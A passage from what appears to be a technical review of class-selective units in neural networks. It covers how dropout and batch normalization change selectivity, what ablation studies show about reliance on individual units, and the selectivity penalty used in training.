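The team also examined the units' responses, using a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had introduced the year before. The method compares each unit with about 1,200 visual concepts, such as objects, parts, textures and colours, that people have outlined in a large set of images. It works as follows:

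1. Find the activity level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of each image and mark the region above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked region and the concept overlap by the total area that they cover together, adding up both areas over all the images.
4. Count the unit as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

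By this measure, channel dropout greatly reduced the number of conv5 units that matched a concept. This is better evidence of a change in selectivity than the ablation result, because it doesn't depend on how well the network performs without a unit. It also suggests that the network did not simply copy its existing concept detectors. Five copies of a bed detector would still count as five matching units, so copying alone would reduce the variety of concepts but not the number of detectors.

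The 0.04 threshold is lenient. If the marked region and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of 8% is enough to pass. Freiesleben (2023) criticizes this threshold in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and notes that even the best examples in the original paper score only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The comparison between networks may therefore be more reliable than the label on any one unit.

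The drop in accuracy also complicates the result, because a network that has learned its task less well may have fewer concept detectors for that reason. The experiment did not include an equally accurate network trained without channel dropout for comparison. A unit can also match a concept very well without being selective for any one class. In a scene classifier, for example, a lamp detector can respond to bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms.

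### Dropout in the layers above

Bau and colleagues had already tested dropout in a different position, the fully connected layers. They trained AlexNet with and without it on an earlier, 205-class version of Places and examined the units in conv5. Without dropout, more units detected textures and fewer detected objects. Chance differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation, because four networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. However, the team trained only one network without dropout. That network's accuracy was 49.2%, compared with about 50.0% for the others.

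In this experiment, dropout in the fully connected layers was associated with more object detectors, while channel dropout in conv5 was associated with fewer concept detectors. The two results are compatible because dropout acted on different layers. Dropout in the fully connected layers never removes a conv5 unit, but it changes how the layers above depend on conv5's output.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect one layer down. When they added channel dropout to conv5, the largest class losses increased for units in conv4, which had no dropout. They described this as compensation. In both experiments, units became more specialized in the layer just below the one with dropout, although the evidence was object detectors in one and class losses in the other.

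A plausible reason is that the simplest way to give many conv5 units the same evidence is to have them all take it from one conv4 unit. The network can then lose any of those conv5 units, but it depends more heavily on the conv4 unit. If so, channel dropout moves some of the reliance on single units to a layer that dropout doesn't protect. Neither team traced the connections between layers to check this.

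The pattern is harder to see when every hidden layer uses dropout. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.3 in the first hidden layer and 0.4 in the second. Most units in the first layer carried less information about the digit than any unit in the second. Class information usually increases with depth, but the gap between the layers was wider with dropout than with weight decay. An average over the whole network could hide such differences between layers.

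### Local codes in a small network

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) looked for local codes instead. They built 500 artificial patterns of 500 bits each and divided them into ten classes of 50. Each class had its own block of 50 positions that were all ones in every pattern of that class. The remaining bits were random. The network had a single hidden layer, whose units had activities ranging from 0 to 1.

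A unit counted as a local code if its activity separated all the patterns in one class from all the others by more than 0.05. For a unit that turns on for its class, the size of the separation is

gap = lowest activity for any pattern in the class − highest activity for any pattern outside it

The researchers also found units that were off for one class and on for the rest. Such units are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If a unit's activities were randomly ordered, the probability that all 50 patterns of a given class would rank above the other 450 would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

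They trained between 220 and 310 networks at each dropout rate and counted the local codes in each one:

| Dropout rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of local codes | 18.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 73.8 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 24.5 |
| Lowest and highest count | 8–34 | 4–29 | 7–41 | 15–57 | 0–125 |

The mean number of local codes is 2.3 lower at a dropout rate of 0.2 than without dropout. This difference is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.5, the rate used in the scene classifier, the mean is only 12% higher than without dropout. The large increases occur at 0.7 and 0.9, which are higher than the rates normally used in training.

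At a dropout rate of 0.9, the number of local codes also varied widely between networks. At least one had none and another had 125, although all the networks reached 100% accuracy on the patterns. Local codes are therefore only one of the ways a network can cope with heavy dropout.

### Why dropout might favour local codes

Gale and colleagues explained the increase by comparing two ways of representing a class at a dropout rate of 0.2. If a pattern across many units represents the class, nearly every mask removes some of those units and about 20% of the pattern's information. If a single unit represents the class, 80% of masks leave it untouched and the other 20% remove it. Duplicate units can protect against that complete loss.

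Whether this favours local codes depends on how many units can be dropped before the next layer fails. Suppose a distributed code uses 100 units and the dropout rate is 0.2. If the next layer fails when more than ten units are missing, the distributed code survives only about 0.6% of masks, and a single local code is much safer. If the next layer can tolerate the loss of 30 units, the distributed code survives more than 99% of masks and is safer than a single local code.

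The argument is weaker because dropout trains the next layer to tolerate this kind of damage. In the linear model with squared error, a contribution shared equally among 100 units has a hundredth of the dropout penalty it would have if it came from one unit. The penalty is therefore lower for several local codes for the same class than for a single local code, but it is no lower for local codes than for a distributed code of the same total strength.

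The counts also don't fit the researchers' example, which used a dropout rate of 0.2, the only rate they tested at which the number of local codes fell. Perhaps the network can make its distributed codes robust enough at low rates, and local codes become useful only when most of the layer is dropped. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Even at a dropout rate of 0.9, local codes alone could not have kept the network accurate during training. A mean of 73.8 local codes is about seven per class, and a dropout mask removes all seven 48% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take 29 local codes per class, or 290 in total. The networks must also have used other units, whose selectivity the study did not report.

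### Measures that disagree

The two 2018 experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. The cat-and-dog unit from the introduction, which averages 4 for each animal, has a selectivity index of 0.8 but is not a local code. Its lowest activity for a cat is at most 4, and its highest activity for a dog is at least 4, so the gap between cats and all other classes can't be positive. The same is true for dogs.

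The table below shows how far the measures can diverge for units that are either on or off, assuming ten equally common classes. It includes the selectivity index, mutual information, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity, a measure from Amjad and colleagues. KL selectivity compares the distribution of a unit's activity for each class with its distribution over all classes, and takes the largest difference. Mutual information and KL selectivity are in bits.

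| When the unit is on | Selectivity index | Local code | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every cat and nothing else | 1 | Yes | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| For half of the cats and nothing else | 1 | No | 0.19 | 1.20 |
| For every cat and every dog | 0.8 | No | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| For every image of five classes | 0.38 | No | 1 | 1 |
| For everything except cats | 0.06 | Yes | 0.47 | 3.32 |

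The index is at its maximum for a unit that misses half of the cats, but close to zero for a unit that identifies every cat by turning off. Mutual information is highest for the unit that splits the classes into two groups of five, although this unit can't identify any single class.

The number of local codes can therefore rise while the average index falls. Suppose dropout changes five cat-and-dog units into one perfect cat unit and four units that each respond to five classes. The number of local codes rises from zero to one, but the average index falls from 0.8 to 0.51. In the experiments of Gale and colleagues, local codes usually made up no more than 10% of the hidden layer, so most units could still have become less selective.

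Neither team tested this possibility. Zhou and colleagues calculated the selectivity index for units in their baseline network, but they reported the effect of channel dropout in terms of class losses and concept matches. Gale and colleagues reported only local codes. Applying all these measures to the same networks at several dropout rates would show whether the results really conflict.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet and got very different estimates. They argued that such differences had led researchers to different conclusions about when networks learn selective units and what those units do. In their view, the class selectivity index and precision (the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class) made units look much more selective than they were.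 They found no local codes in AlexNet's hidden layers.

This criticism weakens the case for calling a unit a cat detector on the basis of a high index. It also suggests that the increase in local codes may not carry over to ordinary image classifiers. The standard AlexNet trains with dropout at a rate of 0.5 in two fully connected layers, which is evidently not enough to produce local codes from photographs. The comparison does not show whether dropout made the units more or less selective than they would have been without it.

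### Output codes and built-in shortcuts

The experiments also differ in how the network's outputs represent the classes. Image classifiers usually have one output per class and learn to turn on only the correct one, which is called one-hot coding. Gale and colleagues instead gave each class its own pattern of 50 output bits, half of which were ones. When they tried ten one-hot outputs, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer, although they had expected that one-hot outputs might artificially encourage them.

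They suggested that a network needs only a small number of local codes, so it learns few in the hidden layer when the output layer already supplies them. They therefore expected local codes to be rare in the layer just before the output and more likely in the middle and higher layers of a deep network. Conv5 in AlexNet has two hidden layers between it and the output, so one-hot coding may not explain the results there.

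Output coding clearly affects the number of local codes, but this test used networks without dropout. Dropout might increase the very small number of local codes under one-hot coding, or have no effect. Until someone tests dropout with one-hot coding, the counts in the table apply only to networks with distributed outputs.

The artificial data also made local codes unusually easy to learn. A hidden unit can recognize a class by adding up the 50 bits in its block. The total is 50 for every pattern in that class. If a third of the other bits are ones, the same positions add up to only about 17 for patterns from other classes. Gale and colleagues called this a shortcut and weakened it by randomly turning some of the ones in each class's block into zeros. In networks with 500 hidden units, their fitted curve for the number of local codes is

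number of local codes ≈ 20.6 − 30.7 × √P

where P is the fraction of bits changed. Changing 10% of the bits roughly halves the number, and changing about 40% eliminates local codes almost completely. Photographs of a cat have no set of pixels that always take the same value, so early layers have no comparable shortcut. Later layers might find one, since they receive features that the network has already extracted.

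This test also used no dropout. It shows that local codes need something the members of a class share, but not whether the effect of dropout depends on what they share. With weaker shortcuts, dropout might add fewer local codes, or it might make the remaining ones more valuable.

### Selective copies that the network can spare

Duplication could also explain part of the conflict. If dropout produces several units that respond to the same class, each is selective, but the network can do without any one of them. Counting local codes would then show more selective units, but ablating units one at a time would show less dependence on each.

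For example, suppose a single unit provides all the evidence for bedrooms, and removing it lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 20 percentage points. If dropout replaces it with four identical units, any one of which is enough, removing one has no effect, so the largest class loss falls to zero even though there are now four times as many bedroom units. Removing all four together would lower accuracy on bedrooms again.

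Gale and colleagues' results support the first half of this account. With ten classes and an average of 73.8 local codes, many classes must have had several. But the researchers did not ablate any of these units, so they did not show that the network could work without them. The AlexNet experiment tested only the second half, by removing single units. The fall in the number of concept detectors suggests that copying does not fully explain the AlexNet results.

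The network may instead have combined concepts within units. Marshall and Kirchner describe a redundant polysemantic code in which no single unit represents a feature, but a pattern across many units survives dropout. Units in such a code would be less likely to match a human concept, which would fit the conv5 results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* also attributes a fall in the number of features under dropout to redundant encoding. But none of these studies examined the conv5 units for both mixed responses and duplication.

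Network depth may determine which form of redundancy appears. In AlexNet, conv4 could become more specialized when channel dropout disrupted conv5. The small network had only one hidden layer, so any class-selective units had to be in the layer that used dropout. This could be tested by adding a second hidden layer to the small network and applying dropout to only one of the two, which neither 2018 study did.

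### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, another common training technique, has a better-documented effect on selectivity than dropout does. It subtracts each unit's average activity over a small batch of training examples, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps activities in a stable range and speeds up training without removing units.

Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and four without it. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation. Many units in the networks without it had a high selectivity index. With batch normalization, the index was much lower, but mutual information between the units and the classes was higher.

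A unit can lose selectivity and gain information at the same time. In the earlier table, changing a unit that responds only to cats into one that responds to five classes lowers its selectivity index from 1 to 0.38 but raises its mutual information from 0.47 to 1 bit. Several such units can together identify a class if each divides the classes differently. Morcos and colleagues therefore concluded that batch normalization favors units with information about several classes over units that concentrate on one.

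Batch normalization has no dropout rate, so its protection should not end at any particular share of missing units. But the comparison with dropout is indirect, because the 2018 dropout experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST, some with random labels, while the batch normalization experiments used convolutional networks and true labels on CIFAR-10. The results also do not prove that lower selectivity made the networks more robust, since batch normalization changed both and may have affected robustness in other ways.

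In the AlexNet experiments, batch normalization made individual units harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues added it to all the convolutional layers and found far fewer concept detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced the largest class losses in all the convolutional layers, with accuracy similar to the baseline's.

Bau and colleagues suggested that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation, which means replacing its units with new combinations of them. Suppose one unit detects cats and another detects dogs. A rotation could replace them with one unit that gives their sum and another their difference, both scaled by the same constant. The next layer can still recover both signals exactly, but neither new unit responds to just one animal.

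To show how much this could matter, the researchers applied random rotations to the 256 units of conv5 in a trained AlexNet. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer contained the same information and could support the same classifications. A network can therefore lose interpretable units without losing accuracy. The researchers suggested that batch normalization causes such rotations during training, but they offered this only as an intuition, and the experiment does not establish it.

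Freiesleben cites the 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues for the claim that techniques including dropout and batch normalization reduce selectivity but not performance. That study compared selectivity with and without batch normalization, but not with and without dropout. However, channel dropout reduced accuracy in AlexNet, and removing dropout from the fully connected layers left fewer object-detector units.

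The evidence on batch normalization is also mixed. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks with both dropout and batch normalization and found higher mutual information and KL selectivity than with other training methods, especially with rectified units. More units were active in the deeper layers of their CIFAR-10 networks, which may explain part of the increase, because a unit that never responds scores zero on both measures. In one CIFAR-10 network without batch normalization, only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer appeared to be active.

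Their networks with batch normalization also appeared more robust to random ablation. They suggested that combining batch normalization with dropout may increase redundancy in deeper layers, but left a detailed analysis to future work. These networks used both techniques, and the CIFAR-10 study measured a different kind of selectivity in convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether selectivity rose in one case and fell in the other because of the type of network, the measure or the added dropout.

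## What happens when class-selective units are removed

A direct way to test how much a network depends on its selective units is to remove units and compare the damage with their selectivity. Counting the selective units doesn't measure this dependence. Studies of overall performance found that selective units mattered no more than others, and often less. However, removing a single unit sometimes greatly reduced accuracy on one class when studies measured classes individually.

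### Damage to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time from networks trained on true labels and measured how much the test loss rose. They then computed the rank correlation between this rise and the unit's selectivity index. The correlation is 1 if removing a more selective unit always raises the loss more, −1 if it always raises the loss less, and close to 0 if there is no consistent trend.

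In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps were no more important than unselective ones. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage, although the two were somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

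In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In all three networks, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. A unit is harmful only if the network does better without it. A negative correlation can't establish this, because it would also appear if every unit were useful and the selective ones were slightly less so. The results also provide little evidence about dropout, because the researchers mention it only for a separate set of MNIST networks.

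### Damage to individual classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide a network's dependence on selective units, as the class-by-class results for AlexNet in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* show. Removing a conv5 unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

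Each class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing a unit that lowered every class's accuracy by half a point would reduce the average by 0.5 points, more than removing the bed unit did. Overall accuracy therefore gives more weight to units that affect many classes. Selectivity could correlate negatively with the drop in overall accuracy even if selective units were indispensable to their own classes.

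A loss in one class lowers the average more when there are fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, a loss of 23 points in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points. Averaging may therefore explain more of the ImageNet result than of the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For more than half of the 256 units in conv5, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point. Zhou and colleagues also removed units greedily, at each step choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

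A greedy search can exaggerate the damage if it selects and tests units on the same images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) avoids this by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. In a scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, removing the four most important units for ski resorts lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing all but the 20 most important units lowered it only to 77.7%, although accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

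Those four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Houses and trees appear in many kinds of scene, so a unit can be important to a class without being selective for it. Greedy removal shows that a class can depend on a few units, but it selects units by how much damage their removal causes, not by how selective they are.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identifies class-specific units in a general-purpose audio model and then switches them off. On a speech-emotion data set, accuracy fell for anger and happiness but changed little for the other emotions. In a music-genre test, removing 26 units associated with both classical music and jazz had a greater effect than removing random units, but it also improved accuracy on country and pop. Selective units can therefore help their own classes while causing errors in others.

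### Comparison with random directions

Removing anything from a layer is likely to change some predictions, so the largest loss among 365 classes will usually be above zero even if no unit has a special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random directions, each of which is a weighted combination of all the units in the layer. Their procedure was:

1. Apply a random rotation R to the layer's list of activities, h. This gives the same number of new coordinates, z = Rh.
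2. Set one coordinate, z_i, to zero.
3. Apply the inverse rotation and pass the result to the next layer.

The network's output would not change without the second step, which gives the next layer h − (r_i · h) r_i, where r_i is the list of weights that defines the removed direction. Ordinary ablation is the special case where r_i has a weight of 1 for one unit and 0 for all others. Removing each rotated direction in turn takes away the same total squared activity as removing each unit in turn, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

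In AlexNet's conv5 and a late layer of ResNet-18, removing a unit generally reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. Individual units therefore carry more concentrated class information than random combinations of units do.

The control doesn't show that units are important because they are selective. A random direction in conv5 is spread over 256 units, so if only one unit is active, removing the direction reduces that unit's activity by an average of only 1/256, or 0.4%. Removing a unit could therefore do more damage than removing a random direction in any layer where units have distinct functions, even if each function involves several unrelated classes.

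### How well selectivity predicts class damage

Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units tended to cause a larger maximum class loss, and described the correlation as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, called it relatively weak, at about −0.22. The correlation is negative because Zhou and colleagues recorded losses as negative numbers. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

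A correlation of this size means that differences in selectivity rank account for only about 5% of the variation in damage rank. Selectivity is much better at predicting which class will lose the most accuracy when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights. They used the units in three of them to train a simple classifier to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On the other two networks, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

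These findings are compatible because selectivity describes the evidence a unit provides, while the damage from removing the unit also depends on how strongly the next layer uses that evidence and whether other units provide it too.

### Selective units in fully connected layers

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, tested layers that had probably been trained with dropout. They used pretrained versions of AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper image classifier, and removed single units from the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. The test set contained the five images that the networks recognized best from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

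The paper doesn't mention dropout, but the standard training recipes for both networks use it at a rate of 0.5 in exactly these two layers. The researchers didn't compare the networks with versions trained without dropout, so their results can't show what dropout changed.

Removing a single unit had very little effect. The median increase in loss was 0.053% in AlexNet's fc6 and 0.064% in its fc7, and it was smaller still in VGG-19. Removing one highly selective unit (index 0.96) lowered the loss by 0.051%, while removing a less selective unit (index 0.71) raised it by 0.293%.

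The table compares these results with the earlier ones. A positive correlation means that the more selective a unit was, the more damage its removal did, so the table reverses the sign of the figure from Barrett and colleagues.

| Study | Network or layer | Measure of damage | Correlation with selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | MNIST network | Overall loss | 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network | Overall loss | −0.428 |
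| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc6 | Overall loss | −0.43 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc7 | Overall loss | −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc6 | Overall loss | −0.32 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc7 | Overall loss | −0.10 |
| Barrett and colleagues | AlexNet trained on Places | Largest class loss | 0.22 |

Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 that had above-average selectivity and whose removal lowered the overall loss. Removing one of these units typically made the network worse at the unit's preferred class and slightly better at the others. The units therefore helped one class, but by less than their total harm to the other 999.

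When the team removed many units at once, accuracy was highest if the remaining units were a mixture of more and less selective ones, and lower if they were all of one kind. The network therefore wouldn't necessarily do better without any selective units. Even the less selective units were fairly selective, because the team divided the units at the median index. In AlexNet's fc6 the median was 0.90, so a unit with an index of 0.85 counted as non-selective.

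### How copies hide a unit's importance

As with the duplicate bedroom units described earlier, removing one unit at a time can make an important unit look useless. Suppose units A and B are duplicates, either of which is enough to recognize bedrooms, while unit C detects a particular kind of edge and has no copy. Removing them might have these effects:

| Units removed | Loss of accuracy on bedrooms |
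|---|---|
| A | 0 points |
| B | 0 points |
| C | 2 points |
| A and B | 40 points |

Removing one unit at a time would rank C as the most important and give A and B a score of zero. Yet the network depends far more on the information in A and B than on the information in C. If the units are removed in random order, A is removed before B half of the time, and removing it has no effect on performance. The other half of the time, B is already gone, and removing A lowers performance by 40 points. The average drop is 20 points for each of A and B, which better reflects their importance.

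Dropout makes this problem worse because it trains the network to cope without each unit. Let D be the increase in the average training loss when unit A is missing, with the other units dropped at random as usual. At a dropout rate of p, A is missing in a fraction p of the masks, so

average training loss = average loss with A present + p × D

At a dropout rate of 0.5, a class-selective unit is missing from half of the training passes on average, so the training loss includes half of the damage caused by removing it. Without dropout, the network is never trained with the unit missing, so training doesn't directly reduce that damage. Single-unit ablation then measures much the same damage that dropout has already reduced, although with all the other units intact.

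Removing one unit from a layer such as AlexNet's fc6 should have little effect, because training with a dropout rate of 0.5 already removes about 2,048 of its 4,096 units at each step. A near-zero effect could mean that the unit is useless, that other units duplicate it, or that the next layer has learned to rely on other evidence. The channel-dropout result for conv5 is ambiguous in the same way.

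Ablation studies usually set units to zero, which may also make dropout-trained networks look more robust. In the appendix to their earlier paper, Amjad and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average activity in rectified networks trained with dropout on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The difference was large in the second hidden layer. With weight decay, the result was less consistent. Zeroing probably does less damage because dropout trains the next layer to handle units set to zero.

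*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a small-scale test in a language model. Removing the output of one unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of loss. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature from all units at once. The same method could test whether a dropout-trained classifier depends on a class feature even when removing any single unit that represents it has little effect.

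### Removing units in order

Researchers can also remove many units in order of selectivity or class information. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) used this method on fully connected networks in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*. They noted that removing a single unit often has a negligible effect in networks with many spare units. They also cited an MNIST experiment by Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in which removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

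Amjad and colleagues trained 50 networks per setting on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 35 per setting on CIFAR-10. They scored each unit on measures including mutual information, KL selectivity and entropy, which measures how much a unit's activity varies regardless of class. They calculated these scores using only whether a rectified unit was active or silent. They then removed units in order of score, starting with either the lowest or the highest, and compared the results with random removal.

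Ranking all the units in a network together gave results similar to those of Morcos and colleagues, with KL selectivity a poor guide to a unit's importance. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the 101 lowest-entropy units left accuracy 51.2 percentage points lower than removing 101 random units. In similar networks trained with weight decay, the difference was 0.19 points.

This is because first-layer units score lower than second-layer ones, especially in networks trained with dropout. Each of the two hidden layers had 100 units, so removing units in order from lowest score to highest eliminated almost the whole first layer and left the second with very little input. The experiment mainly showed the damage from losing a layer, not the importance of low-scoring units compared with others in the same layer.

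This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Consider four units:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.1 | 8 points |
| 2 | First | 0.2 | 10 points |
| 3 | Second | 0.7 | 1 point |
| 4 | Second | 0.8 | 2 points |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage. But across all four units, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6, because the units in the second layer are more selective and less important.

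When Amjad and colleagues tested each layer separately, a unit's class information usually did predict its importance in rectified networks. In the first layer of the dropout-trained MNIST networks, removing the 80 units with the least mutual information left accuracy 21.9 points higher than removing 80 at random, while removing the 80 with the most left it 47.4 points lower. A dropout-trained network can therefore depend heavily on its most informative units as a group, even if removing almost any one of them has little effect.

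In the second layer, the order hardly mattered, which Amjad and colleagues again attributed to redundancy. However, *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* reports more redundancy in the first layer and more synergy in the last. Redundancy may not always increase with depth, or the two methods may measure different things.

The positive relationship had other exceptions. In smaller FashionMNIST networks with dropout and 20 units per hidden layer, removing the most selective units from the first layer did less damage than removing units at random. Amjad and colleagues suggested that such a small layer needs units with information about several classes. In MNIST networks with both dropout and batch normalization, removing the 80 least selective units from the first layer had about the same effect as removing 80 at random.

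Silent units can also make selectivity look like a better predictor of importance than it is, because their selectivity is zero and removing them does no damage. In layers with many silent units, such as the deeper layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, selectivity may predict importance mainly by separating silent units from active ones.

Simpson's paradox doesn't fully explain why these results differ from those of Morcos and colleagues, who also calculated correlations within layers and found negative ones in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network. That network was convolutional and used batch normalization, and they removed one unit at a time. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

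### Weight size and other predictors

A common predictor of a unit's importance in pruning is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger L1 norms did more damage to both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-affected class. Barrett and colleagues described the L1 norm as one of the best known signals of a feature map's importance.

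Units with large L1 norms are not generally the most selective ones. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between L1 norm and selectivity in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network. In networks trained with dropout, weight size can also be a poor guide to which units can be removed safely. In the pruning experiment by Gomez and colleagues, removing the units with the smallest weights did far more damage after ordinary dropout than without it.

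In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested individual weights in LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They ranked all the weights in each network by absolute value and divided them into ten equal groups.

First, they set one weight at a time to zero and identified the 10% of weights that most affected accuracy. At most about a quarter of these were also among the largest 10%. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size predicted its effect only slightly. The measurement is least reliable in the ResNets, where removing one of millions of weights changes accuracy by little more than noise.

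They also changed all the weights in a group at once. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Largest tenth | Second-largest tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Divide by a constant | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Division changes large weights more than small ones, which exaggerates how important the large ones are. Adding a constant changes every weight by the same amount, so it is a fairer test. In that test, changing the largest tenth of the weights still did about seven times as much damage as changing a random tenth.

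Finally, the researchers fixed one group of weights at zero and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs. The ResNets recovered on CIFAR-10 after losing any group except the largest tenth. When the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands, most of the lasting damage came from a band around the largest 0.1% of weights. The size of this damage is uncertain because, according to the abstract, accuracy remained 10–20% below its original level, but according to the results section, the ResNets fell to about 10%, which is chance. The researchers reported no measure of variation between runs and didn't test selectivity.

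Other recent work suggests that a unit's effect on the output is a better guide to its role than its activity is. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of an image classifier, the features most active for a class were not the ones that led the network to choose it, and some made the correct class less likely. Since the selectivity index is based on average activity, it could label such a feature as strongly selective for a class that the feature makes less likely.

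Units that appear in several independently trained networks may also be especially important. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matches units between two language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2. Of the 36,864 Pythia units examined, 2,672 had a counterpart in GPT-2. Removing all 2,672 worsened Pythia's predictions much more than removing the same number of unmatched units from the same layers.

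## Whether networks need to learn class-selective units

Ablation shows what a trained network loses without a unit, but not whether the network had to learn selective units, because the rest of the network learned its weights with that unit present. If removing a unit selective for cats lowers accuracy on cats, a network that never developed such a unit might still recognize cats just as well. The unit may also matter even if removing it has no effect, since other units may do the same job.

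Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by controlling how selective units became during training and then measuring the trained networks' accuracy. Batch normalization and dropout may also change selectivity, but only indirectly and while changing many other properties of the network.

### The selectivity penalty

The class selectivity index changes smoothly as a network's weights change, so it can be part of the quantity that training minimizes. Leavitt and Morcos used

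loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

where the classification loss is the usual logistic loss. If α is negative, selective units raise the loss and training discourages them. If α is positive, training encourages them. The mean selectivity comes from three steps:

1. Compute the index SI of every unit u in every layer l from the current batch of training images.
2. Average the index over the U units of each layer.
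3. Average the results over the L layers.

As a formula, mean selectivity = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U) Σ_u SI.

Averaging within layers first keeps large layers from dominating. Suppose one layer has two units with indices of 0.2 and 0.4, and another has eight units with indices of 0.7. The layer averages are 0.3 and 0.7, so the mean selectivity is 0.5. Averaging all ten units together would give 0.62. The penalty excludes the output layer, where each unit stands for one class and must be selective.

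### Training with less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They also trained ResNet20, a smaller network of the same type, and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies from different random starting points. The table gives test accuracy relative to the same network trained without the penalty:

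| Network | Mean selectivity without penalty | Mean selectivity with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, α = −1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2 points |
| ResNet18, α = −3 | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

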